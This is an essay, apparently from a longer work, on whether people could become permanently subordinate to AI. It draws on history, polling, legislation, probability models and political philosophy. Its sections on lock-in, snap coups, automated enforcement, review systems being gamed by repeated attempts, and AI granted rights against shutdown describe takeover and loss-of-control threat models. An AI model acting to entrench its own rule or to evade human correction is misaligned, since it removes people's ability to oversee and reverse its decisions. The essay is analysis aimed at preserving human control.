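Haiti is the only case in which slaves overthrew their masters and founded a lasting independent country. The revolt began in August 1791 on the sugar plantations of the north. Enslaved people outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one, and some had been soldiers in Africa. These advantages might not have been enough if their masters had stayed united, but the French Revolution had set royalists against republicans and white colonists against free people of colour. Then Britain and Spain went to war with France and invaded the colony.

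This rivalry gave the rebels leverage that most slaves never had, because each side needed soldiers. Spain recruited rebel leaders, and in 1793 French officials in the colony, close to defeat, declared the slaves free to win them over. The government in Paris extended abolition to its other colonies the following year. When Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to restore French control, the former slaves fought it, and yellow fever killed its soldiers faster than he could replace them. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

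Competition usually makes it harder to refuse a technology, because rivals can profit from whatever one side gives up. In Haiti, however, competition helped the rebels, because a rival power could profit from their freedom. Something similar might happen if governments that ruled through machines came into conflict, but only if they still had some use for people.

The Haitians still faced great hardship after slavery ended. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who became the colony's ruler, made people return to the plantations under military discipline because sugar and coffee exports paid for his army. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs to compensate the former owners. But nobody managed to restore slavery, so the revolution did more than replace one master with another.

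### Disputes over AI at work

A recent American labour dispute suggests that workers can still bargain over automation while employers need them. In October 2024 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and ships had few other places to unload. The contract they approved in February 2025 restricts automation at the ports until 2030.

Video game performers struck over AI from July 2024 until the summer of 2025. Their new contract requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital copy of their voice or body, and it lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. Without the right to suspend consent, a company could keep using a striking performer's copy, and the performer would have little reason to strike.

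Other workers see no such opening. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

### Voting against data centres

Americans have found more leverage over the data centres that AI runs in. These need land, electricity, often a lot of water, and usually permission from a local council. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had counted 28 local measures on data centres by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. By the day after the elections of 3 November 2026, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026)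 reported that 46 of the results favoured tighter control. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and defeated the governor, Greg Abbott.

Abbott had promised that the state would stop issuing new permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that an advocacy group then found some permits were still going out, and officials had to shut down the automatic system that issued them. They could do so as soon as somebody noticed, so they had failed to supervise the system but had not lost control of it.

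Residents can win local victories, but developers can easily get round them. In Aurora, Colorado, residents fought a 500-megawatt data centre project for months, and on 23 November 2026 the mayor announced that the developer had given up. The council paused new applications across much of the city that evening. OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026) reported that Microsoft had applied to build another data centre just hours before the pause took effect. The council had also left land further east open to developers. One resident complained that fighting "city by city, plot of land by plot of land" was not working.

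She was describing the same difficulty the ten firms had. A town that refuses a data centre gives up the tax revenue, and the next town can collect it. Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson (2026) write in *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* that local elected officials make many of the decisions to approve projects in Indiana, Missouri, Ohio and Pennsylvania, but that state law can override them on some issues. Many officials say they fear their state would not let them pass a moratorium. Most of the pauses are also temporary, and lawyers writing in The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) think courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent ban. Meanwhile, Levy (2026) reports in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that five companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres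 in 2026.

Many opponents of data centres are not trying to stop AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey in which 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A quiet data centre in a desert with its own power supply would meet most of these objections.

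Still, voters connect the two subjects. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), a report on exit polls, found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that those voters were more likely to oppose having a data centre nearby. Like Hobbes's tax collector, a data centre may be a convenient target for people who are worried about AI itself, which is much harder to picket.

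### Using it anyway

The public that votes against data centres is also using more AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day. It also found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Two-thirds of adults under 30 used chatbots, the highest share of any age group. They were also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people over 50.

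People who use AI and also want it restricted may not be inconsistent. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports a poll in which 57% called AI bad for society and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. But 50% said AI was good for them personally. A student who gives up her chatbot loses its help with her essays and does nothing noticeable to slow AI down. She might sensibly keep using it and vote for a law that restricts everyone, including her.

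Half the country had not taken up chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) reports that 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Lack of interest may not keep them away from AI for long. In the February survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% of adults were reading AI answers without using a chatbot, some of them probably without ever having decided to.

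### From public opinion to law

In a September poll of 2,140 Americans, about eight in ten said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans largely agreed. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and people can support human control in a poll without acting on it.

Congress had not turned that wish into law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven AI bills left committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing models and let the government block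 dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring companies to get approval first. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and prefers a voluntary accord that the heads of the main AI companies signed in September (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, including at least 11 Republican senators.

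Some states have moved faster. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists a California law in force since January 2026, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and yearly audits in Illinois from 2028. In Utah, the White House helped kill a safety bill by calling it "unfixable". Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in the primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

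Voters can evidently still punish politicians over AI. So far they have won mostly delay and disclosure, and the proposals before Congress deal mainly with dangerous models. A law that kept every dangerous model off the market could still let firms hand their ordinary work to safe models, department by department.

### If machines did most of the work

If machines did most of the work, the dockworkers' leverage and the slave's power to cost her owner money by working slowly would largely disappear. A few people might keep some bargaining power because the law reserved a job for them or customers insisted on a human, but a strike by musicians, for example, would not stop the food supply.

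People could still vote after automation, since voting does not require a job. Their votes would remain useful as long as officials obeyed the result and the government still controlled the machines. But voting would probably protect people less once the government no longer needed their work or taxes, so laws that protect voters' control would be easier to win before automation than after.

Machines would still need land, power and cooling. Data centres are large and hard to hide, so an international limit on them may be easier to check than a ban on cloning, which somebody could break in a small laboratory. But governments would be far more tempted to cheat, because cloning offered them almost nothing, whereas a country that kept building AI while others stopped might gain a great deal of wealth and military strength.

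Physical sabotage might also remain possible, at least until machines guarded the sites. Labourers who burned a threshing machine in 1830 could go back to the flail the next morning, and nobody starved. But if the same computers ran the farms, the hospitals and the water supply, an attack on them would hurt the attackers and their neighbours first.

A society could deliberately keep alternatives to its machines, as the Amish keep horses. It would have to pay people to practise work that machines did better, even through long periods when nothing went wrong. The labourers of 1830 needed no such paid practice, because most of them had threshed with a flail all their lives.

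## Could subordination become permanent?

People are permanently subordinate if they have lost influence over the important decisions and have no realistic way of regaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses much the same definition and warns that long duration alone does not prove permanence. Five centuries of machine rule would not be permanent if people could still end it later. To show that it was permanent, someone would have to explain why people would remain unable to regain their influence.

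Handing machines a great deal of work isn't enough to make subordination permanent either. GideonF (2025) argues in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that fully automated organisations could run indefinitely without the loss of power becoming permanent, so long as people could still coordinate to switch them off. David Manheim replied in the comments that people have less control now than this debate assumes. Even in a democracy, a majority of citizens can't reliably make a particular company shut down a data centre. A realistic way to regain power could therefore mean winning elections and changing the law, or a revolt with a reasonable chance of success, rather than getting one's way at once.

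### A small chance over a very long time

According to the restlessness argument, a revolt will eventually succeed, but that depends on whether its chance of success declines over time. Suppose that in every decade people have a 1% chance of overthrowing the machines that rule them. The probability that the machines would still be in charge is about 37% after 1,000 years (0.99 to the 100th power) and about 0.004% after 10,000 years.

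If the chance instead shrank by a tenth each decade, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, subordination would have about a 90% probability of lasting for ever. The rulers would face about half of the total danger in the first 70 years.

In general, let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on be the chance of a successful revolt in each decade, given that none has succeeded before. The probability that subordination lasts for ever is

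(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × …

If every chance is below 1, this product is greater than zero only when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. The shrinking chances add up to 10%, while the sum for a constant 1% chance grows without limit.

| Chance of a successful revolt per decade | Still subordinate after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
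| Starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each decade | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Shrinks in the same way, but never below 0.1% | 84% | 34% | 0 |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 95% | 93% | 0 |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how likely people would be to overthrow a kind of government that has never existed. In the bottom row, a revolt is certain to succeed eventually, but people would have to wait far longer than the universe has existed for an even chance of seeing it, so that certainty is of no practical use to them. The row above is more hopeful, because subordination will end if something keeps the chance of a successful revolt from falling below some fixed level, even a low one.

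People living under machine rule would find it hard to tell whether their chances of a successful revolt were shrinking. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that the chance stays at 1% per decade or that it starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each decade. After 1,000 years without a successful revolt, they should be about 71% confident that the chance is shrinking, because rulers are much more likely to last that long if it is.

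### Losing control again

A successful revolt may not last. Suppose that people who govern themselves have a 2% chance of losing control in each decade, and that people who have lost it have a 1% chance of getting it back. Periods of self-government then last 500 years on average and periods of subordination 1,000 years, so people spend two-thirds of the long run subordinate. The general formula is

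subordinate share = chance of loss ÷ (chance of loss + chance of recovery).

To bring the share down to one-third, people would have to make recovery four times as likely or loss a quarter as likely.

Each time people lose control, their subordination could also become permanent. Suppose that in every decade of subordination the rulers also have a 0.1% chance of permanently preventing recovery. On average, people would lose control 11 times before a loss became permanent, which would take about 15,500 years.

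Careful oversight doesn't necessarily prevent another loss. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) considers a government that controls its AI systems by recording their decisions and reviewing them against stable criteria. A later government with illiberal aims inherits this arrangement and can keep trying until it finds an abuse that passes the review. If each attempt had a 2% chance of passing, a hundred attempts would give it an 87% chance of finding at least one.

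### Soldiers who can refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that these people can refuse orders. A government that badly mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup, or its army may stand aside while someone else overthrows it. In Petrograd in 1917, troops who had fired on crowds mutinied the next day, and the tsar abdicated within the week. But one refusal is seldom enough. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government jailed him and used other commanders.

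Automated forces could remove this check because drones, unlike soldiers, have no relatives in the crowd. They would also reduce the number of people a ruler has to keep loyal. A crackdown that needs 10,000 soldiers may fail if a few thousand hesitate, but a ruler who needs only a dozen technicians can choose them carefully and pay them well.

Engineers could design police robots to refuse illegal orders, which would protect people as long as the law itself protected them. But GideonF notes that machines that faithfully follow the law would also enforce laws written to keep a ruler in power.

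Kulveit and colleagues also expect that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it could put pressure on anyone. Suppose a country of 50 million people contains 5,000 plotters, and a program that reads everyone's messages flags 90% of the plotters and 1% of everybody else. It would flag about 504,000 people, fewer than one in a hundred of them plotters. Human detectives could not investigate so many people, but cheap machine labour might make it possible to check every name, and a ruler willing to punish the innocent would not need to check.

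Rebels could use new technology too. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that technology might help them share information. But they would be at a disadvantage if the government controlled the best systems and the network. They would also have fewer recruits if people had forgotten how to run things for themselves, or if drugs and upbringing had changed what people wanted.

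### Rulers who never die

Even a ruler with perfect control of his subjects grows old and has to be replaced. The American economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by accident or because of something inherent in them. Hitler's regime fell in a war, but the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death. In his answer, excerpted in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan concluded that a regime can last only if it solves the problem of succession. As long as free countries exist, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad may weaken their faith in the system.

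*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from human ones. A dictator might even name an AI system as his heir because he trusts it more than his children.

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that such rule could last. Lock-in is a situation that is practically impossible to reverse, and AGI is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that would pursue those goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

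The first step in their argument relies on ordinary error correction. Suppose a regime stores its founding instructions on 11 computers, and each has a 1% chance per year of corrupting its copy. Once a year, the computers compare copies and restore the version that most of them hold. The instructions are lost only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in two billion each year. Human institutions have nothing so reliable, because every new generation of priests or judges has to learn the founders' wishes.

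Even a perfect copy of an instruction has to be interpreted in circumstances its author did not foresee. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could keep copies of its original AI systems, or of digitally copied human minds, and restart them to ask what they would have wanted.

This part of the argument is weaker than the part about storage. The one-in-two-billion figure assumes that computers fail independently, so it wouldn't hold if all 11 shared a design flaw. Preserving a goal also doesn't guarantee that later machines will pursue it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that steering an AI system reliably is already difficult, and making the same behaviour persist across many generations of systems would presumably be harder. A regime could avoid some of this risk by refusing to upgrade its machines, but only if nobody else was building better ones.

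### A world without rivals

Rivals have ended many regimes, and divisions among rival powers helped Haiti's slaves to free themselves. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger. The longest forecasts by Finnveden and his co-authors also depend on who holds power. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up a lasting institution and gave it the means to defend itself, nothing else on Earth could easily dislodge it.

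This conflicts with the usual remedy for gradual loss of control, which is to impose a penalty that no competitor can escape. An authority strong enough to impose it on every country might also be strong enough to rule them all. 80,000 Hours recognizes both dangers and doesn't claim to know how to weigh them. To reduce the risk of creating such a ruler, countries could give an international inspectorate power over a few very large data centres and nothing else, though that would restrain only the most advanced AI.

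Published estimates of the risk of stable totalitarianism are low. Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's guess of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1%. Even if the technology works and a dictator tries to make his rule permanent, it gives him only a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% a century, so the two guesses roughly agree. Both are mostly judgement, and neither covers a system that nobody controls.

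### Lock-in with nobody in charge

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes two kinds of value lock-in that the philosopher William MacAskill had treated together. In the first, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids any departure from its values. In the second, competition gradually favours whichever values spread best until they are the most common everywhere, without anyone taking over. A successful revolt against the ruling power could end the first kind, but the second would survive the fall of any one government or company.

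Reliable off switches might not prevent permanent subordination. GideonF assumes that even very powerful AI systems shut down when asked, and describes eight ways in which people could still lose power permanently. For example, a company that ever used its switch might lose its business to companies that never did, or shutting down the systems might cut off food and medicine. People might also give up the switch because they had become attached to AI systems or believed the systems could suffer. They might grant the systems a legal right not to be shut down, and put it in a constitutional clause that no later parliament may amend, like the one that protects human dignity in Germany.

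*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that AI systems could lock in the moral views of the period when they were built. A system designed in 1850 to allocate public money fairly might have ignored women's wishes, and one designed in 2026 probably has blind spots that nobody has noticed yet. People normally correct such mistakes by changing the rules, so the mistakes would become permanent only if people could no longer see or change the rules.

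### What could keep the chance from vanishing

Machines break down, and a serious enough failure might give people a chance to regain control. Suppose such a failure occurs every 10,000 years on average, and people succeed in one out of ten. Their chance of regaining control would then never fall below 0.01% per decade. Subordination would eventually end, but after 100,000 years on average. A failure that freed people might also starve them, as in Forster's story.

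Rivalry among rulers would probably give people more frequent chances to regain power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system uses it to overthrow every existing political and military authority. A dictator would have to fear his own engineers, and perhaps other AI systems. But most coups replace one ruler with another. If a ruler had a 10% chance of falling each decade, and one fall in 20 returned power to the people, the chance of recovery would be only 0.5% per decade.

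Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks advanced technology could remove many past causes of social change, including ageing, death and natural disasters. He thinks competition between societies might survive and prevent lock-in. If it did, the world would keep changing, but the changes might not return control to people.

Resistance might come much earlier. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up a loss of control but omit feedback that slows it. As people came to fear what AI was doing, they might organise, provoke a political conflict and lead countries to take different paths. This is a good reason to doubt that the loss would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to regain control once machines run the police and the power stations.

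People would also keep evolving for as long as they had children, so no ruler could rely on its subjects staying the same. But they might slowly become more obedient rather than less if the regime made life easier for obedient parents. The regime could also adapt much faster than its subjects, since it could update its software overnight and human evolution takes many generations.

Some people might escape by leaving Earth. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a governor there would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth. Daily control from Earth would be impossible, but a ruler could send loyal machines on the same ship. Settlement would therefore help mainly if free people left first. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists widespread space settlement among the developments that could have extremely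 long-lasting effects, which could be good or bad depending on who went. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on GideonF's essay, suggested that humanity would not be permanently disempowered if people governed a smaller civilisation of their own while AI systems ran the wider one. Anyone left on Earth could still be subordinate to machines.

### Rights to reverse decisions

People could also try to use the law to keep recovery possible. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* recommends remedies that undo contested decisions before they have lasted long enough to matter. It also recommends limiting who can learn from a review system's internal feedback, so that a hostile government couldn't use it to practise getting round the rules.

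One such remedy would be an expiry date. Suppose a city lets a program run its housing office for ten years, after which the arrangement lapses unless residents vote to renew it. The program's supporters would have to win that vote, so people who want the office back would not have to organise a campaign. Residents could take the office back only if the city kept enough trained staff to run it, and if the people who could cut off the program's access answered to someone other than its supplier.

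Competition would make these rights harder to keep. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more wealth people give up under a limit, the more they gain by evading it. A city that pays for idle housing officers has less money for houses. GideonF suggests that organisations deciding whether to use their vetoes could face the same trap as the ten firms.

A government might try to make the right of reversal permanent by using AI systems that refuse to enforce any law abolishing elections. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a technology able to lock in good principles could also lock in malicious ones. Even well-meant rules could cause trouble if their designers were mistaken, as people designing such rules in 1850 would have been. A safer version would protect only people's power to change the other rules, and several independent institutions would check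 that the machines still obeyed it.

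## Would subordination be bad if people were content?

Keeping the power to overrule machines would take money and effort, and people might wonder why they should bother if the machines governed well. Imagine a country that a machine has governed for 200 years. Its people are healthy, rich, safe and content. They cannot dismiss the machine, and nobody has ever disobeyed it, so nobody knows what it would do if someone did. Whether they have lost anything important depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that.

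### If only happiness counts

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that pleasure and the absence of pain are the only things good in themselves. If he was right, these people have lost nothing, provided they feel at least as good as they would if they governed themselves. Other philosophers think a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On this view too, most of them have lost little, because hardly anyone in the country wants to govern. But it implies that a citizen who longed to vote would be missing something even if she felt cheerful most of the time.

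One objection is that these wants may be adaptive preferences, formed under two centuries of machine rule. Some philosophers respond by counting only the wants people would have if they fully understood the alternatives. But someone then has to work out what those wants are, and in this country the machine would be the best qualified to do it.

Even if only happiness matters, subordination is risky in practice because the machine might not always govern well. Suppose people's happiness is 10 a year under a good machine and 7 when they govern themselves. Each year there is a 1% chance that the machine goes wrong permanently, which reduces happiness to 0. If people can dismiss it, they have one bad year and then govern themselves.

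| Arrangement | Average happiness over 100 years |
|---|---|
| People govern themselves | 7 |
| A machine they cannot dismiss | 6.3 |
| A machine they can dismiss | 8.8 |
| The same, with a 1% chance each year that they dismiss a good machine by mistake | 8.2 |

These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If voters were much more likely to dismiss a good machine than the machine was to go wrong, someone who cared only about happiness would want to take away their power to dismiss it. But it would be hard to know that a machine was that reliable. A machine with a 0.75% chance of going wrong each year would be no better than self-government over a century, but it would still have about a 22% chance of governing well for 200 years.

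### Achievement and self-direction

John Stuart Mill considered a very similar case in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), in answer to the common claim that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He supposed a despot who was good and saw everything, and asked what sort of people would grow up under him. He pictured "one man of superhuman mental activity" running the affairs of a passive people, who would gradually stop thinking about their common affairs because their thoughts could change nothing.

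If achievement and self-direction matter in themselves, as many philosophers believe, the people in the machine's country have lost a great deal. They can write novels and bring up children, but the machine is responsible for the low crime and excellent hospitals, and the people have had no chance to make their own mistakes.

But people can still achieve a great deal under a master. When Joseph Haydn joined Prince Esterházy's household in 1761, his contract required him to wear a uniform, compose whatever the prince ordered and get permission before writing for anyone else. He went on to write some of the greatest music of his century. His case suggests that subordination threatens self-direction much more than it threatens achievement.

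A defender of the machine could add that citizens of a large democracy have very little individual control anyway. A single voter among ten million will almost never decide an election, so each of the machine's subjects has lost only a tiny share of control. Mill answered that citizens also serve on juries and hold local offices, where one person's judgement can decide something. That is true of those who do, but most people rarely do either. The loss is easier to see for the people as a group, since ten million voters can together change their country's direction and the machine's subjects cannot.

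### The kind master

On Pettit's republican view, people ruled by a machine are unfree however well it treats them, because it could interfere in their lives at will. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this view to superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that, if people were lucky, the machines might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and that making AI friendly would not make people free, because freedom requires a kind of equality that pets and owners lack.

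Pettit's argument for this view, in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's point that a prisoner does not become free by ceasing to want to leave his cell. If he did, a government could free people just by talking them out of their desires. Pettit then imagines a prisoner who flatters his jailer until the jailer leaves the door open. He argues that anyone who agrees with Berlin about the first prisoner should also deny that the second is free, since the jailer still decides whether the door stays open.

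Haydn's musicians were in a similar position. According to the usual story, in 1772 the prince kept them at his summer palace long after they had expected to go home to their families. Haydn wrote a symphony in which the players stop one by one, snuff out their candles and leave. The prince took the hint and let them go, but only because he was willing to. The machine's subjects may likewise have avoided trouble for 200 years by learning what it would allow.

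Critics of republicanism such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, if the machine would almost certainly never interfere, its subjects are almost as free as if it could not interfere. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2025) also suggests that being dominated by a friendly superintelligent AI might not be so bad. Many religious people believe that God could interfere in anything they do and answers to nobody, yet they do not feel wronged. If domination by a perfectly good master is harmless, domination by a good enough machine might be nearly harmless too.

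The comparison is helpful but has limits. Believers usually think God cannot stop being good, whereas somebody could hack a machine or install a bad update. Many also think God leaves them free to disobey, but nobody in the machine's country has ever tried to disobey it.

Even if the republicans are right about freedom, they have not shown that freedom outweighs everything else. A mother whose child would have died under human government might agree that she is unfree under machine rule and still prefer it.

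### Banks's Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a much livelier society than the machine's country. His Culture, the setting of a series of novels beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), has about thirty trillion people, no money and nothing resembling laws. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and many of the giant ring-shaped habitats where most people live. Humans stay healthy for more than three centuries and work only as a hobby.

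Restless humans can join Contact, which deals with other civilisations, or its secret service, Special Circumstances. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a champion game player called Gurgeh is bored with winning. After a drone blackmails him, he travels to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through an enormous game. He has the most exciting time of his life and helps to bring down the empire, then learns that the machines had been using him to do this.

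Banks defended the Culture in his 1994 essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*. He thought that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, and that the Culture's humans would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty. Contact's good works let them feel useful, even if most of them only hear about those works. People who crave power can play elaborate games in which they rule worlds.

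Banks also gave humans political rights. Anyone, human or machine, can call a vote on any issue at any time, and everyone affected has one vote. People who dislike the Culture may leave, although they lose access to its technology and Contact monitors them. Banks thought that personal freedom would also reveal what was wrong with the society. For example, people in the Culture can easily change sex, so if women were treated badly, there would soon be a shortage of them.

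Yet he described humans aboard the starships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, objects to this in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. The Minds have similarly replaced humans as the main characters and don't need their help. Yudkowsky thinks humans "need to be needed", and that a small part in a project any Mind could do better cannot meet that need. He adds that relieving suffering cannot give life a lasting meaning, because one day there may be nobody left to rescue.

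His objection would apply even if the Minds never used anyone as they used Gurgeh. He suggests keeping superintelligences out of the places where humans live their lives, creating people who don't mind being overshadowed, or letting humans gradually grow into Minds themselves. A commenter replied that, if growth were gradual, somebody among six billion people would want to grow much faster than the rest and could then make everyone else's efforts pointless. Another commenter argued that humans need the Minds to protect them from people who would otherwise seize power. That is a reason to have guardians, but their protection would not give humans anything to do.

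In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this problem in a world where machines can do everything better than people. People would lose paid work and, more seriously, many unpaid activities would lose their point. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their heads. Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoyed for their own sake. He thinks purpose would be harder to keep, but that some would survive.

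People can find purpose in goals that include doing the thing themselves. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a robot that drops it in is no help. Other people can also give someone a purpose. If a man's daughter wants him to cook her birthday dinner himself, a machine can't do it for him, however well it cooks.

The birthday dinner example partly answers Yudkowsky, because the daughter needs her father in particular. But it would not satisfy someone who wanted to end a famine or discover a law of nature. Bostrom largely assumes that the world has solved its problems of government, so he is writing more about usefulness than about who rules. A person could have plenty to do, and people who needed her, while living under a machine she could never remove from power.

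### Delegation that people can withdraw

Handing a decision to a machine does not make people subordinate if they can take it back. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates. Voters have no direct say over the rates, but Parliament can take the power back by passing an ordinary law, and in an economic emergency the Treasury can give the Bank orders. But a legal right to take back a decision does little to protect people unless they know when to use it, have a tolerable alternative and can enforce their choice.

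British sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, suffered because they lacked knowledge. From 1999 a faulty computer system called Horizon showed money missing from many of their accounts. They could not find the faults that caused these shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 people. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People in that position could vote on whether to dismiss a machine, but they would have little basis for deciding.

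People who understand an arrangement and have every right to reject it may still have to accept it if they have no tolerable alternative. This happened in Greece in July 2015, when more than 61% of voters rejected the bailout terms set by other European governments and lenders. The banks were already closed and running short of cash, and leaving the euro might have wrecked the economy, so just over a week later the government accepted terms that were at least as harsh.

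A city that votes to dismiss the program running its police can enforce that decision only if someone else can cut off the program's access. In the Culture, machines usually carry out and monitor the results of votes, while humans take turns as liaison officers. A vote to dismiss the Minds would therefore succeed only if the Minds cooperated.

The Culture does no better at giving people alternatives. When its citizens voted on whether to fight a great war, the minority who wanted peace broke away and kept millions of ships and hundreds of habitats. But those ships would have had Minds of their own, and anyone who renounces the Culture altogether has to give up its technology. Humans can choose among Minds but seem unable to overrule them all. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Minds as governing the worlds people live in. That is fair even though citizens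 vote, so the Culture's humans are subordinate, though their lives are very pleasant.

Suppose the people in the machine's country gained the knowledge, alternatives and power they needed to dismiss it, and then voted every ten years to keep it. Their daily lives might hardly change, but they would no longer be subordinate. Bentham would see this change mainly as insurance against the machine going wrong. Pettit would say the machine had gone from being their master to being their servant.

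### The dispute of November 2026

The argument over handing decisions to AI became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources, people familiar with discussions inside the company, compared this to self-driving cars. Once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and by the same reasoning it may be irrational, or even wrong, to keep control of decisions that AI makes better.

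Bentham might have agreed, as long as the AI stayed reliable. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination and can sell the car, so the comparison is a better argument for delegating authority than for giving it up permanently.

Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had argued that month for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. In a passage of his post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang said he believed AI could give everyone more control over their lives, but that this would probably require the whole industry to act very differently from the "default path".

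Dario Amodei called the charge against him absurd and, in a post that NDTV Profit printed, compared government by AI to autocracy. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have said for thousands of years that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. By that reasoning, he would have to reject a country run by a machine, however well it governed.

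He distinguished this from letting AI do particular tasks, about which he had mixed views. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control without building anything different.

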